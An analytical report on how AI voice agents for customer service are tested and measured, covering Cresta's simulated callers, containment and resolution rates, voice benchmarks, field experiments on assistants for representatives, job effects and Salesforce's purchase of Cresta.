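Cresta tests its voice agents with simulated callers, according to its own articles. Each caller is a language model with a goal, a personality and account details, and Cresta bases many of them on a client's past conversations. It runs the same scenario dozens of times because a voice agent can respond differently each time.

Each requirement must have a yes-or-no answer. One example in Cresta's *Introducing AI Agent Testing 2.0* is that the agent must verify a caller's identity before disclosing account details. Cresta's rule of thumb is that someone with no background knowledge should reach the same verdict from the transcript alone. A language model grades requirements about wording, and ordinary software checks facts such as whether the agent called a tool. People then review a sample of the language model's verdicts and correct the requirements that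 produce wrong verdicts. Cresta says this cut false alarms by more than half at one retailer.

The tests have found problems that a simple checklist would probably miss. A retailer's AI agent handled ordinary returns correctly but failed when the customer said the item was a gift. A healthcare company's agent treated urgent appointment requests like routine ones. Cresta does not name either company, and it naturally picks examples in which its testing worked.

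A test that looks only at transcripts can miss poor audio, slow replies and badly handled interruptions. To measure latency, Cresta recommends placing simulated calls over the real phone connection and recording them from the caller's side. Even then, simulated callers may be easier to handle than real ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are more patient than real people and have perfect memories. The callers' interruptions are also artificial. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) reproduces the instructions for them, which call for roughly one "mm-hm" for every four to six sentences of extended speech. The simulated callers also make mistakes, which caused between 10% and 21% of the failed calls that Ray and colleagues reviewed.

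Cresta tries to measure realism with blind tests of whether people or AI can tell its simulated conversations from real ones, Customer Service Manager reports. Individual conversations could be convincing enough to pass even if too few of the simulated callers had bad lines, strong accents or unusual problems. Cresta therefore also applies the requirements to real conversations after release. When the software breaks a requirement, Cresta can build a new simulated caller from that conversation to test the fix.

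## How well does the software work for callers and representatives?

Simulated callers can expose faults before a release, but an airline also needs to know how many real callers got what they phoned for. Suppliers often report the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a transfer to a person. The resolution rate, the share in which the software solved the customer's problem, is harder to measure. It can't be higher than the containment rate if it counts only problems the software solved alone.

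Suppose the airline's voice agent takes 1,000 calls and 650 of them end without a transfer, which is a containment rate of 65%. In 100 of those 650 calls, the caller gives up, and in another 50, the caller phones again later with the same problem. The agent solves the caller's problem in the remaining 500, so its resolution rate is 50%.

The 100 callers who gave up are the hardest to identify, because a hang-up looks much the same in the records whether the caller was satisfied or fed up. A common substitute is to count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't get in touch about it again within a few days. Here that method would give a resolution rate of 60%, because it excludes the 50 callers who phoned again but counts the 100 who gave up as solved. An airline could see 65%, 60% or 50% for the same calls, depending on the supplier's method.

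The terms vary too. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) defines containment as the share of calls that the automated system resolves without handing off to a person, so the 50% figure would count as containment. A buyer should get each supplier's definition in writing before comparing two suppliers.

Callers' own reports are a limited guide to whether the software worked. In a second test, described in *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) had simulated customers phone a utility's billing line. The voice agent had failed the task in 54% of the 2,072 calls in which the customers considered their goal met. A caller who hears that a payment has gone through can't see whether the software recorded the right amount. Real customers might notice a mistake only when the next bill arrives, long after answering a satisfaction survey.

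How often the software offers a transfer can also be a misleading guide to how often people are transferred. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a randomized comparison of two versions of a conversational assistant, with about 1,300 users each. The new version offered to connect users to a person in 2.5% of its replies, compared with 9.6% for the old version. But the share of contacts that reached a person was nearly the same, at 8.2% for the new version and 8.6% for the old.

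### Benchmark scores

The best-known benchmark for customer service agents is τ-bench, which Sierra launched in June 2024. A language model plays a customer, and the agent gets a company's rules and tools. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in, so an agent fails if it claims to have moved a flight but didn't change the booking. The original had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Its successor added phone-company problems in which the customer also has to act. Success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of acting alone, *DuplexWorld* reports.

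In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added tests of voice calls and of searches through internal company documents. The voice part, τ-Voice, has 278 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. The three voice systems that Ray and colleagues tested completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with noise, interruptions and varied accents. The best voice system completed 40% of the airline tasks under the harder conditions, compared with 83% for GPT-5 in text.

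Newer voice models do much better. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on 150 tasks in each of six languages. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, completed 75% on average, while the best configurations from OpenAI and Google completed 56% and 54%. In the earlier study, xAI's previous model completed only 51% with clean audio. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't give an exact rate of improvement, but better models are probably the main reason for the higher score.

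Grok's calls were also longer, averaging 24.7 minutes compared with about 12 to 14 minutes for the other systems. In a third of them, Grok talked for more than 45 seconds without a break. An airline that looked only at the completion score would miss these problems, which its callers would notice.

Meyer and colleagues work at Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform they used. Their first test had 100 scenarios about bank cards, and about a third of the callers pressured the agent, for example to skip a required step. Eleven voice agents completed between 43% and 71% of the calls. In the second test, callers made two to four requests each, some were angry, and some had a television on in the background. Fourteen voice agents completed between 17% and 45% of the calls.

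| Test | Published | Medium | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRMArena-Pro, from Salesforce | May 2025 | Text | About 58% with one message, 35% in a longer conversation |
| τ-Voice, from Ray and colleagues | March 2026 | Voice | 31% to 51% with clean audio, 26% to 38% under harder conditions |
| VAmoS Bench, from Meyer and colleagues | July 2026 | Voice | 43% to 71% |
| τ-Multilingual, from Ray and colleagues | September 2026 | Voice | 36% to 75% |
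| VAmoS Energy, from Meyer and colleagues | September 2026 | Voice | 17% to 45% |

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), the oldest result in the table, comes from Salesforce's own researchers and covers sales and service work in a CRM. Its two scores are for the leading models of the time. The drop to 35% in longer conversations is relevant to phone calls, because callers rarely give all the details at once. Agents did best at carrying out set workflows, where the top ones passed 83% of tasks when they got the whole request in one message. These scores are a year and a half old, though, and are weak evidence of what Salesforce's products can do now.

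The scores in the second Veris test are low partly because the researchers deliberately picked difficult combinations of requests. In earlier trial runs, their reference agent completed 84% of calls with one request, 74% with two, 63% with three and 25% with four. They also counted a transfer to a person as a failure, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a contact center a transfer is often the right decision. An airline that gave its voice agent only simple rebookings should expect a much higher success rate than 45%.

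Background speech lowered the completion rate the most. The agents completed 39% of calls with clean audio and 41% with street noise, but only 9% with a television on, and some agents responded to speech from the television. The researchers had left noise reduction off in at least two of the systems, so a supplier that configures its product carefully could probably avoid some of these failures.

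None of these tests includes Cresta, but they offer some evidence on whether the software around the language model, which is most of what Cresta sells, matters. Six of the agents in the second Veris test used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and their completion rates ranged from 17% to 36%. A good supplier can therefore make a large difference with the same model. But a combination of GPT-4.1 mini and Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for voice agents, came first in the bank test and last in the utility test. The configurations may have differed, but a high rank in one benchmark is still weak evidence of how well an agent would handle another company's calls.

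Agents can also struggle to find and apply a company's rules. Sierra's τ-Banking test measures how well they do this with a bank's internal documents. When Sierra tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the best score was about 63 points short of perfect. The gap is probably smaller with newer models. An airline's compensation rules could cause similar problems, even for an agent that hears every word correctly.

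### Succeeding every time

Most benchmark scores give the chance that an agent succeeds on one attempt. The τ-bench family also uses a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this chance is *pᵏ*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would then have about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

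One in ten callers would have a problem, not 57%, because each traveler makes only one call. The measure is useful for distinguishing between agents with the same average success rate. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task. Another might always handle 90 tasks out of 100 and always fail the other ten, so its chance of eight successes on a randomly chosen task is 90%. The second agent is easier to manage because the airline can send those ten kinds of calls to representatives.

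Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. Meyer and colleagues ran each of 100 tasks three times, and a typical agent succeeded at least once and failed at least once on 45 of them. The researchers changed the background noise between attempts, which explains some of the variation.

A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence, since an agent that fails half the time still has an even chance of passing it. Cresta already runs its test scenarios dozens of times, so it could calculate pass^k for any customer that asks.

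### Experiments with real people

Field experiments avoid the problems of simulated callers, but researchers have published few on voice agents. Those cover work that only partly resembles what a modern agent does when answering service calls.

The least favorable result comes from debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues studied calls to borrowers with a late payment, partly through a randomized experiment. The AI callers were substantially less effective than people. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments. The researchers suggest that a promise made to a machine may feel less binding. This matters for Cresta's sales and retention calls, where the software has to persuade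 the caller, but much less for calls from travelers who already want to change a flight.

Voice agents did better in job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or a voice agent. Human recruiters then made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the voice agent were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. The agent's interviews were more consistent, which seems to have drawn out more useful information. A voice agent that collects the facts of an insurance claim or a lost bag does similar work, but it also has to act on those facts.

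*Voice-based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that is closer to Cresta's market. A large telecom company replaced its recorded phone menus with voice AI. Complaints fell in some cases, but when the software misunderstood callers, more of them wanted to speak to a person and their outcomes got worse. Because the experiment compared voice AI with phone menus, it can't show how voice AI compares with a representative.

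The most detailed evidence on an AI agent that serves customers directly comes from typed chats at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analyzed an August 2024 experiment with 647 representatives and about 681,000 chats. Alibaba randomly gave some of the representatives an AI agent to supervise. The agent took only standard problems, which made up about 6% of chats, and the representatives stepped in when it got stuck.

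On those standard problems, chats became 17% shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within seven days. But customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings for the representatives' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the representatives could give those customers more attention.

The agent finished 35% of its chats without help (its containment rate), on problems that Alibaba had already picked as suitable. Those chats took 65% less time than similar ones handled by representatives, and repeat contacts were again about the same. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower. The researchers attributed this to the agent's communication style, but some customers might also dislike dealing with software. Matching representatives on repeat contacts is a modest achievement, because 43% of all chats in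 the experiment led to another contact about the same issue.

Transfers worked well or badly depending on when they happened. When the monitoring software detected a problem the AI agent couldn't handle and a representative took over, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start. When the software transferred a chat because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points. Representatives also tried less hard in these chats. Ratings fell less when representatives chose to take over, which they usually did earlier.

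These comparisons by type of transfer use matched chats, so they are less reliable than the randomized results. The agent also ran on a 2024 language model, and typed chats don't have the delays and recognition errors of a phone call. Still, the finding on timing probably applies to phone calls, where callers can get irritated faster. It supports Cresta's decision to let supervisors watch live calls and force a transfer, as long as someone has time to watch them.

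The University of Cologne planned an experiment for late 2025 with fully automated calls to customers, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Justification for AI Use* (2025). It compares two ways for the software to introduce itself, so it won't show whether customers would have done better with a person.

### Figures from Cresta and its customers

There seems to be no published randomized trial of Cresta's voice agent. The public figures come from the company and its customers, and the most specific is still the drop in transfers at Brinks Home, from 30% to 8% of calls. Representatives handled those calls, so the figure isn't a containment rate for a voice agent. It also doesn't show whether more callers had their problem solved on the first call or whether the calls took longer. Companies tend to buy such software when their results are unusually bad, so some improvement would often follow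 without it. Cresta chooses which customers to feature, so its average customer has probably seen a smaller change.

The loan company's voice agent scored much worse once Cresta checked its use of the identity tool, so any other success rate Cresta reports may also depend on how it graded the calls.

Dina reported no resolution rates for the customers that Salesforce named. A large customer could produce much better evidence fairly cheaply. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a suitable experiment in online shops. Software randomly sent visitors to human sales staff, one of two AI agents or no chat, and the study compared the staff with the AI agents only during staffed hours. An airline could run the same kind of test on rebooking calls for a month, then count how many travelers flew on the new date without calling again.

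### Suggestions for representatives

The evidence is stronger for software that helps representatives. The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which appeared in a journal in 2025. It covers more than 5,000 customer support representatives at a large business software company. The representatives answered customers by text chat, and an assistant built on an early GPT language model suggested replies they could use or ignore.

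The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare representatives who had it with others who were still waiting. According to seiroito's reading notes, published as *Generative AI at work*, the rollout took place between fall 2020 and winter 2021, and managers chose who went first, giving some priority to more productive representatives. A simple comparison of users and non-users would therefore have made the assistant look too good, so the researchers instead measured how each representative's results changed over time. This accounts for lasting differences between people, but it can't fully rule out that managers picked representatives who were about to improve anyway.

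Representatives with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to the updated version of *Generative AI at Work*. The 2023 version reported 14%.

The gains varied widely with experience and skill. In the 2023 version, novices and low-skilled representatives improved by 34%. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, puts the gain for less experienced representatives at up to 30%, apparently based on a later version. The most experienced and skilled representatives became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The gains probably differed because the assistant passed on the habits of the best representatives, who had little to learn from it. The researchers also found signs that representatives learned from the suggestions, and that their English became more fluent, particularly outside the United States.

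Customers' messages became more positive and fewer representatives quit, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), another review. The turnover result is harder to interpret than the productivity result because each person can leave only once, so the researchers can't compare the same representative before and after getting the software. If the drop in turnover is real, it could be worth a lot to employers, since figures Cresta's founder gave in 2020 imply that each new representative performs fully for only about four months before leaving.

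The study does not name the assistant's supplier, so its results aren't necessarily a test of Cresta's software. But the assistant did much the same job as Cresta's Agent Assist, so the study is good evidence that this type of product can work. It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to phone calls, because representatives in a chat can read a suggestion before answering, while those on the phone have to read and listen at once.

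### Later studies found smaller gains

Alibaba also tested an assistant for representatives, this time assigning it at random. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, followed 5,940 representatives with less than a year's experience for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat.

The average effects were small. Representatives with access to the assistant identified the problem 8% (about three seconds) faster and finished chats 1% faster. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points out of five. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within three days did not change, so the assistant did not solve more problems.

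The effect was small partly because representatives used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of them never used the assistant at all. If it made no difference in the other chats, the time saved per use would be four or five times as large, or around 5%. That is still well below 15%, although the 15% figure measures issues resolved per hour rather than chat length. Alibaba's assistant also stopped after the opening stage, and its representatives already had standard procedures and a library of prepared replies, so it probably had less to add than the assistant in *Generative AI at Work*.

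The weakest representatives at Alibaba again gained the most. The top fifth got lower customer ratings and more repeat contacts with the assistant than without it. All the representatives were fairly new to the job, so the difference can't come from long experience. They handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent more time away from a customer after using a suggestion. This problem should be less common with Cresta's guidance for calls, because a phone call takes up a representative's whole attention.

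A smaller experiment had similar results. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long randomized trial by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 representatives and over 250,000 conversations. Suggestions made replies faster and customers more positive, but they worked poorly when the company had already let the customer down. A traveler calling about a canceled flight would often be in that position.

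These studies suggest that Cresta's guidance would help an airline most when it hires many new people, and that giving it to everyone could make the best representatives worse. An airline could test this by switching the suggestions off for a random group of its strongest staff. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a Stanford study listed in the AEA RCT Registry, will examine whether such gains among sales and support workers at a large technology company come from workers improving or from the less productive ones leaving. It is due to end this month.

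### Jobs

If representatives resolve 15% more issues per hour, a company with the same number of issues needs about 13% fewer hours of work. It could cut jobs, leave vacancies unfilled or answer calls faster. Voice agents could reduce the hours much further, but only for calls they resolve. In the example of 1,000 calls, a manager who planned staffing from the 65% containment rate would leave out the 50 people who call again.

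Salesforce has used its own support department to promote AI agents. Benioff said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Salesforce later said it had stopped filling many vacancies and had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other work, so the drop of 4,000 was not all layoffs. The drop is also weak evidence of what Cresta's customers could save, since Salesforce's support work is mostly not phone calls from consumers.

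Some companies cut jobs too early. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that a new voice bot had made 45 jobs unnecessary, then reversed the cuts within weeks and admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed. The staff union said call volumes had been rising. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 representatives. A year later its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

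These cases show that companies can misjudge the savings, but not how often they do. Even a reliable productivity study can't measure the effect on total employment, because it leaves out how many more customers would call if waits were shorter. An airline that buys Cresta would be safer measuring repeat calls and resolution rates for a few months before deciding on staffing.

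## Why does Salesforce want Cresta when it already sells AI service agents?

Salesforce already owned two products that could answer customers' phone calls when it agreed to buy Cresta. It built one, Agentforce Voice, and acquired the other by buying Fin. Salesforce says it is buying Cresta to link conversations to customer records, but it could do most of that through a partnership. A more likely reason is that Cresta is further ahead in handling difficult calls at large companies, and Salesforce stands to lose revenue if another company's software answers those calls.

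### What Salesforce built itself

Salesforce launched Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, in 2024. Companies write instructions for an agent and choose which actions it may take, such as looking up an order. Salesforce says Agentforce's annual recurring revenue reached $1.2 billion in the quarter to April 30, 2026, about three times the figure a year earlier.

Agentforce Voice brought those agents to the phone. Morgan, in *Salesforce Launches Agentforce Voice With Agents That ‘Understand Emotion’*, expected it to become widely available on October 21, 2025, and thought Salesforce might be late to the market. Salesforce can't have lacked the basic design, because Agentforce Voice is a chain of the same general kind as Cresta's. A layer called Salesforce Voice transcribes the audio from the company's contact-center platform, Agentforce works out what to do, and a synthetic voice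 gives the reply.

Agentforce Voice suits only some kinds of calls. Salesforce's *From Chat to Calls*, a guide for the people who set up the software, recommends it for calls where the answer is already in Salesforce and the customer mostly wants speed, such as balance checks, reservation cancellations, shipment tracking and store hours. The guide describes only incoming calls and advises starting with two or three types. A company also needs Salesforce Voice first, so an airline with a separate Genesys phone system would have to connect the two before switching on a voice agent. The guide probably dates from early 2026, and Salesforce may have removed some of these limits since.

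Salesforce was already trying to handle requests like the traveler's about the Sunday flight, though. According to Salesforce's *How Voice AI Is Reshaping the $135 Billion Call Center Industry* (2025), the travel company Engine, which has more than a million customers and 100 front-line representatives, tested Agentforce Voice on changing and canceling reservations. The article doesn't give a resolution rate for the test.

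In March 2026 Salesforce moved into telephony with Agentforce Contact Center, which can supply phone numbers and carry calls itself. It launched as an add-on for customers in the United States and Canada, according to Salesforce's *Introducing the Agentic Contact Center*. It also has tools for representatives. Techzine's *Salesforce makes Contact Center much more effective with Agentforce* describes software that transcribes a call live, attaches it to the customer's record, summarizes it and can advise a representative to offer a loyal customer a discount. Supervisors can see customers' mood across all calls instead of a sample. Cresta sells versions of nearly all of this. Techzine found that much of the technology was not new and that heavy users of Salesforce would benefit most.

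Salesforce also has voice researchers. It had already bought the voice AI company Tenyx, as Grazitti's *Predicting a New Era* describes. In September 2026 its research group presented Resonance, a family of voice models trained in-house, according to Salesforce's *Sessions at Dreamforce 2026*. That month Salesforce also announced Koa, a reasoning model it developed with NVIDIA for CRM work.

### Fin, and how the three products overlap

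Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin on September 10, according to *Salesforce Acquisitions in 2026* (Picu, 2026). Fin was founded in 2011 as Intercom and changed its name in March 2026. Fin's AI agent answers phone calls as well as chats, emails and text messages.

Salesforce presented Fin as the quick option and Agentforce as the customizable one. To set up a task in Fin, a developer describes in ordinary language when the software should act and what it should do, connects it to other systems (for example, an inventory database to answer questions about stock), and tests it on simulated conversations (Deutscher, 2026, *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B*). Fin also has its own language model, Apex, which it said in February solved 2.8% more support problems than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. That lead is small, and newer models have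 since overtaken Sonnet 4.6.

Salesforce doesn't seem much worried about selling overlapping products. Ten days after it announced the Fin deal, it launched Help Agent, another product meant to make AI customer service easier to set up (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment*).

| | Agentforce | Fin | Cresta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Phone, chat and messaging | Phone, chat, email, text messages, WhatsApp and Slack | Phone, chat and email |
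| Main customers | Companies that already use Salesforce, including very large ones | Small and some mid-sized companies | Large companies |
| Own models | Resonance for voice, Koa for reasoning | Apex | Ocean-1 |
| Guidance for representatives | Yes, in Agentforce Contact Center | Salesforce's announcement mentions none | Yes, since 2020 |
| Other suppliers' systems | More than 20 contact-center platforms, through Salesforce Voice | Connects to a company's existing systems | Genesys, Five9 and Amazon for calls; Salesforce, Zendesk and ServiceNow for records |

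The entry for Cresta's model, Ocean-1, is the least certain because it comes from a software directory, Agentiada's *Cresta*. The directory describes the model as trained on millions of customer conversations. Cresta also uses other companies' models.

Agentforce, Fin and Cresta all answer phone calls, so they overlap most in the area where Salesforce says it needs Cresta. Fin and Cresta mostly serve companies of different sizes, which makes it easier to justify owning both. Agentforce and Cresta are harder to tell apart, because Salesforce already sells large companies the same two kinds of software as Cresta, for automated calls and for representatives. The clearest difference is that Cresta can work for a company that uses neither Salesforce Voice nor Salesforce's CRM.

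Cresta has also moved toward work that Agentforce was built for. Cresta's *Information for AI Assistants and LLMs* lists a product called Deputy Agent, which completes tasks that follow from a conversation and some that don't involve one. For example, it could process the traveler's hotel claim after the call. Salesforce would have to decide whether Agentforce or Deputy Agent does that job, and it has not announced a decision.

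### Did Salesforce need to own Cresta?

Salesforce justifies the deal by pointing to the difficulty of voice and the value of linking conversations to customers' records and to outcomes. The evidence on background noise, slow replies and misheard amounts supports the claim that voice is difficult. The argument about records is easier to test, because companies that Salesforce doesn't own already make many of the same connections.

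The voice agent needs the traveler's record at the start of the call, and Sacra lists Salesforce among the CRM systems that Cresta already works with. If a representative takes over, the suggestions should appear on the screen where the record is open. Google already does this, and Google Cloud's *Agent Assist for Salesforce voice with Genesys CX Cloud* explains how to show its suggestions inside Salesforce's console during a call that Genesys carries. NiCE's *Salesforce Assist* explains how to do the reverse and send a live transcript to Salesforce's own tools for representatives. After the call, the transcript should go into the customer's history. Salesforce said in 2025 that its voice products already did that for calls handled by people and by software.

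Salesforce sells this kind of access as a product called AIforce, which lets outside AI agents use a company's Salesforce data and workflows. When it announced a partnership with Anthropic, Salesforce (2026) said AIforce does this "without complicated and costly integrations". The partnership lets salespeople update their records from inside Claude, using 37 prebuilt skills. If the claim about cost is right, an independent Cresta could also connect through AIforce.

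Connecting a call to its outcome is harder, and buying Cresta solves only part of the problem. The CRM can show whether the traveler contacted the airline again, if the airline logs every channel there. The reservation system records whether the traveler flew on Sunday and what the ticket cost. Salesforce wouldn't own that system even after the deal, so the airline would still need to connect it.

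Owning Cresta would give Salesforce more control than a partnership does. Salesforce could put Cresta's testing and scoring tools into Agentforce. An independent Cresta would have little reason to allow this, because it would be helping a competitor. Salesforce could also sell everything under one contract and take responsibility when the parts fail to work together. It could decide which connections Cresta's engineers build first, whereas an independent Cresta also has to serve customers who use Zendesk and ServiceNow. Ownership would also prevent another company from buying Cresta and ending the partnership.

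Zeus Kerravala of ZK Research made a related argument about Agentforce Contact Center in March, saying that companies face an "integration tax" when customer data, AI and voice are in separate systems, according to CX Today's *Big CX News from Salesforce, Zendesk, NiCE & AWS*. Cresta would reduce that burden only after Salesforce had done the integration work itself, and until then customers would be buying two systems from one company.

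Salesforce's control of Cresta also has a drawback for some of Cresta's customers. The promise that Dina reports covers their contact-center and telephony platforms but doesn't mention rival CRM software. A company that keeps its records in Zendesk therefore has more reason to ask whether Cresta will keep supporting its software than one that runs its calls on Genesys.

### A better product for harder calls

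Salesforce may have concluded that its own voice agent wasn't good enough for large companies. This is an inference, but it fits the order of events. Salesforce bought Tenyx, spent about a year building Agentforce Voice, added a phone system and bought Fin, yet it still agreed to buy another voice company. In its guide, Salesforce steered customers toward simple calls, whereas it describes Cresta's agents as handling complex ones.

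In *Salesforce's $3.6B Fin Grab* (Fisher, 2026), Kerravala explains the Fin deal by saying that Fin fills real gaps in Salesforce's products, and compares Fin's resolution rate of about 76% with roughly 60% for Agentforce. The two products have different customers and may count resolutions differently, so the 16-point difference doesn't measure how much better Fin is. Kerravala also made these comments months before the Cresta deal, and Cresta has published no comparable rate.

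Salesforce would also get Cresta's staff. Cresta says it has more than 600 employees, many of whom presumably know how to make voice agents work with large companies' old phone and booking systems. Benioff praised Fin's AI team when he announced that deal, so hiring was probably a motive there too. Salesforce already employs people who train voice models, so it would gain more from staff who have deployed voice agents at companies like Marriott than from another group of model researchers.

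Cresta's customers are a weaker reason for the deal. Companies as large as Marriott and United Airlines often buy software from Salesforce already, so Cresta would mostly help Salesforce sell more to its existing customers. That can still be valuable, because a voice agent that handles thousands of calls a day is harder to replace than a small trial.

Salesforce may also have wanted to keep Cresta away from a rival. Zendesk, which competes with Service Cloud, announced plans this year to buy Forethought, an AI agent company, in what CX Today describes as Zendesk's largest deal in nearly 20 years. Genesys and Five9, which sell contact-center platforms, already owned shares in Cresta. A company like these could have used Cresta to make Salesforce's software less important to its customers. This is a guess, because there is no public evidence that anyone else bid for Cresta.

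### Fewer representatives, fewer subscriptions

Salesforce has traditionally charged for Service Cloud by the number of people who use it. If software takes over their work, a customer needs fewer subscriptions.

A contact center with 1,000 representatives, each handling 1,000 calls a month, would pay Salesforce $150,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of $150 per representative. If a voice agent took 30% of the calls and the center cut its staff in proportion, Salesforce would earn $105,000. It would lose $45,000 a month, or 15 cents for each of the 300,000 calls the voice agent handles.

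Salesforce could easily recover that amount if it owned the voice agent. At OpenAI's price for GPT-Live, the voice part of a five-minute call costs 25 cents, so Salesforce would need to charge about 40 cents plus its other costs. The article on Engine cites an estimate that call centers spend $5 or more to resolve a call, so Salesforce could charge well above 40 cents and still save them money. But if Sierra's voice agent takes the calls, Sierra gets the new revenue and Salesforce still loses the $45,000.

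The real numbers will differ, and some customers would keep all their representatives and answer calls faster. But the example shows why Salesforce would rather sell the automation than only supply the records it uses. Picu, who writes for a consultancy that installs Salesforce software, sees "a new stream of usage-based revenue" as one aim of this year's acquisitions. Charging per call also makes that revenue depend on quality, since a company will stop sending calls to a voice agent that doesn't solve problems.

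Investors had worried for some time about AI's effect on software companies, and Newsio's *Salesforce adds voice calling to Agentforce AI customer service software* (2025) partly attributed the pressure on Salesforce's shares to this concern. By October 2025 the shares had fallen about 28% that year, while the Nasdaq had risen about 15%. Besides fewer subscriptions, the worry is that workers might do everything through a chatbot and rarely open Salesforce. Benioff answers that AI tools are of little use without the data in platforms like Salesforce's, according to Millward's *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (2026).

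Voice data could weaken that answer. In the CX Today podcast *Is Agentforce Contact Center the fix for CX fragmentation*, a guest named Michels called Salesforce's move into contact centers a pivot forced by pressure on the CRM business. If AI can extract facts directly from conversations, a company may depend less on what its staff type into a CRM. A transcript would show that the traveler had complained about a canceled flight even if the representative never noted it. On this view, Salesforce needs to own the software that captures conversations because much of the useful data will come from them.

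Salesforce could plausibly be buying Cresta to defend its business, but that doesn't explain why it chose Cresta in particular. Agentforce and Fin also earn money from automated conversations, and Agentforce Contact Center already records calls. Defense is a convincing motive only if Cresta can win calls that Salesforce would lose with those products alone.

### The other purchases of 2026

Cresta is one of at least nine companies that Salesforce bought or agreed to buy in deals completed or announced this year.

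| Company | Stage of the deal | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Completed March 2 | Information from sales conversations, including video calls |
| Qualified | Completed April 1 | AI agents that talk to website visitors and pick out likely buyers |
| Contentful | Completed September 1 | Content for personalized websites and apps |
| Fin | Completed September 10 | A ready-made customer service agent |
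| Listen Labs | Completed November 2, according to Salesforce | AI-assisted customer interviews and simulated people |
| Loops | Agreement announced by November 3 | Monitoring of business results, with explanations of changes |
| Braze | Agreement announced October 20 | Marketing messages across channels, and AI that helps decide what to send |
| Rune | Plan announced days before Cresta | National security software |
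| Cresta | Agreement announced November 2 | Voice agents and guidance for representatives |

Picu still listed the Listen Labs deal as pending on November 3, but Salesforce's own announcement says it completed the purchase the day before.

Most of these companies help a business talk to customers or learn from what they say. An airline could use Qualified's software to answer a visitor looking at group fares, Braze's to send a message about a canceled flight, and Cresta's to take the call that follows. Picu thinks Salesforce is making the purchases to own more of the process between what a customer says and what the company does about it, with Agentforce carrying out the action.

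Some of Salesforce's other purchases could also make Cresta more useful. Listen Labs' simulated people might help create more realistic callers for testing, although Salesforce has announced no such plan. Momentum is closer to a duplicate of Cresta Insights. Salesforce bought Momentum to extract information from conversations and pass it to AI agents, and Cresta Insights does much the same for contact center calls.

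Rune doesn't fit the pattern, and Loops fits it only loosely, since Salesforce plans to use it in Tableau, its data analysis software. So the list doesn't prove that Salesforce bought these companies under a single plan. Picu considers the strategy credible but expects integration to be the hard part, even without accounting for the overlap between Cresta, Fin and Agentforce in handling phone calls.

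### Who Salesforce is competing with

Sierra is the most direct competitor. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, helped start it in 2023, and its agents began answering phone calls in 2024. By October 2025 it was valued at $10 billion and had customers including the security company ADT, the radio company SiriusXM and the lender SoFi, according to Newsio. Morgan wrote that Agentforce Voice put Salesforce in direct competition with Sierra, and that Sierra charged by the number of automated interactions while Salesforce charged by the length of conversations or the tasks completed. Charging by length gives a supplier little reason to keep calls short.

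Decagon, a San Francisco company also founded in 2023, sells AI agents for phone calls, chats and emails. Neither Sierra nor Decagon has a CRM business to protect, so both can work with whatever records system a customer already has. Cresta had the same advantage but will lose some of it if buyers start to see the company as part of Salesforce.

Contact-center platform companies already carry the calls. Sacra's *Cresta overlays existing contact center infrastructure* points out that Genesys, NICE, Talkdesk, Five9 and the big cloud companies can add features like Cresta's to their own products. A customer may accept a slightly worse voice agent if it comes with the phone system. Sacra expects the winners to be companies that either own the platform or have the best software for running on other companies' platforms.

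With Cresta, Salesforce could try to serve both companies willing to move their calls to Agentforce Contact Center and those that keep their current phone systems. Large companies are often slow to replace a phone system that works, and in March CXM's *Salesforce Launches Agentforce Contact Centre* expressed doubt that Salesforce was ready to support a mass migration. Serving both groups may be the best commercial reason to buy Cresta instead of only improving Agentforce Voice, but it depends on cooperation from platform companies that Salesforce now competes with.

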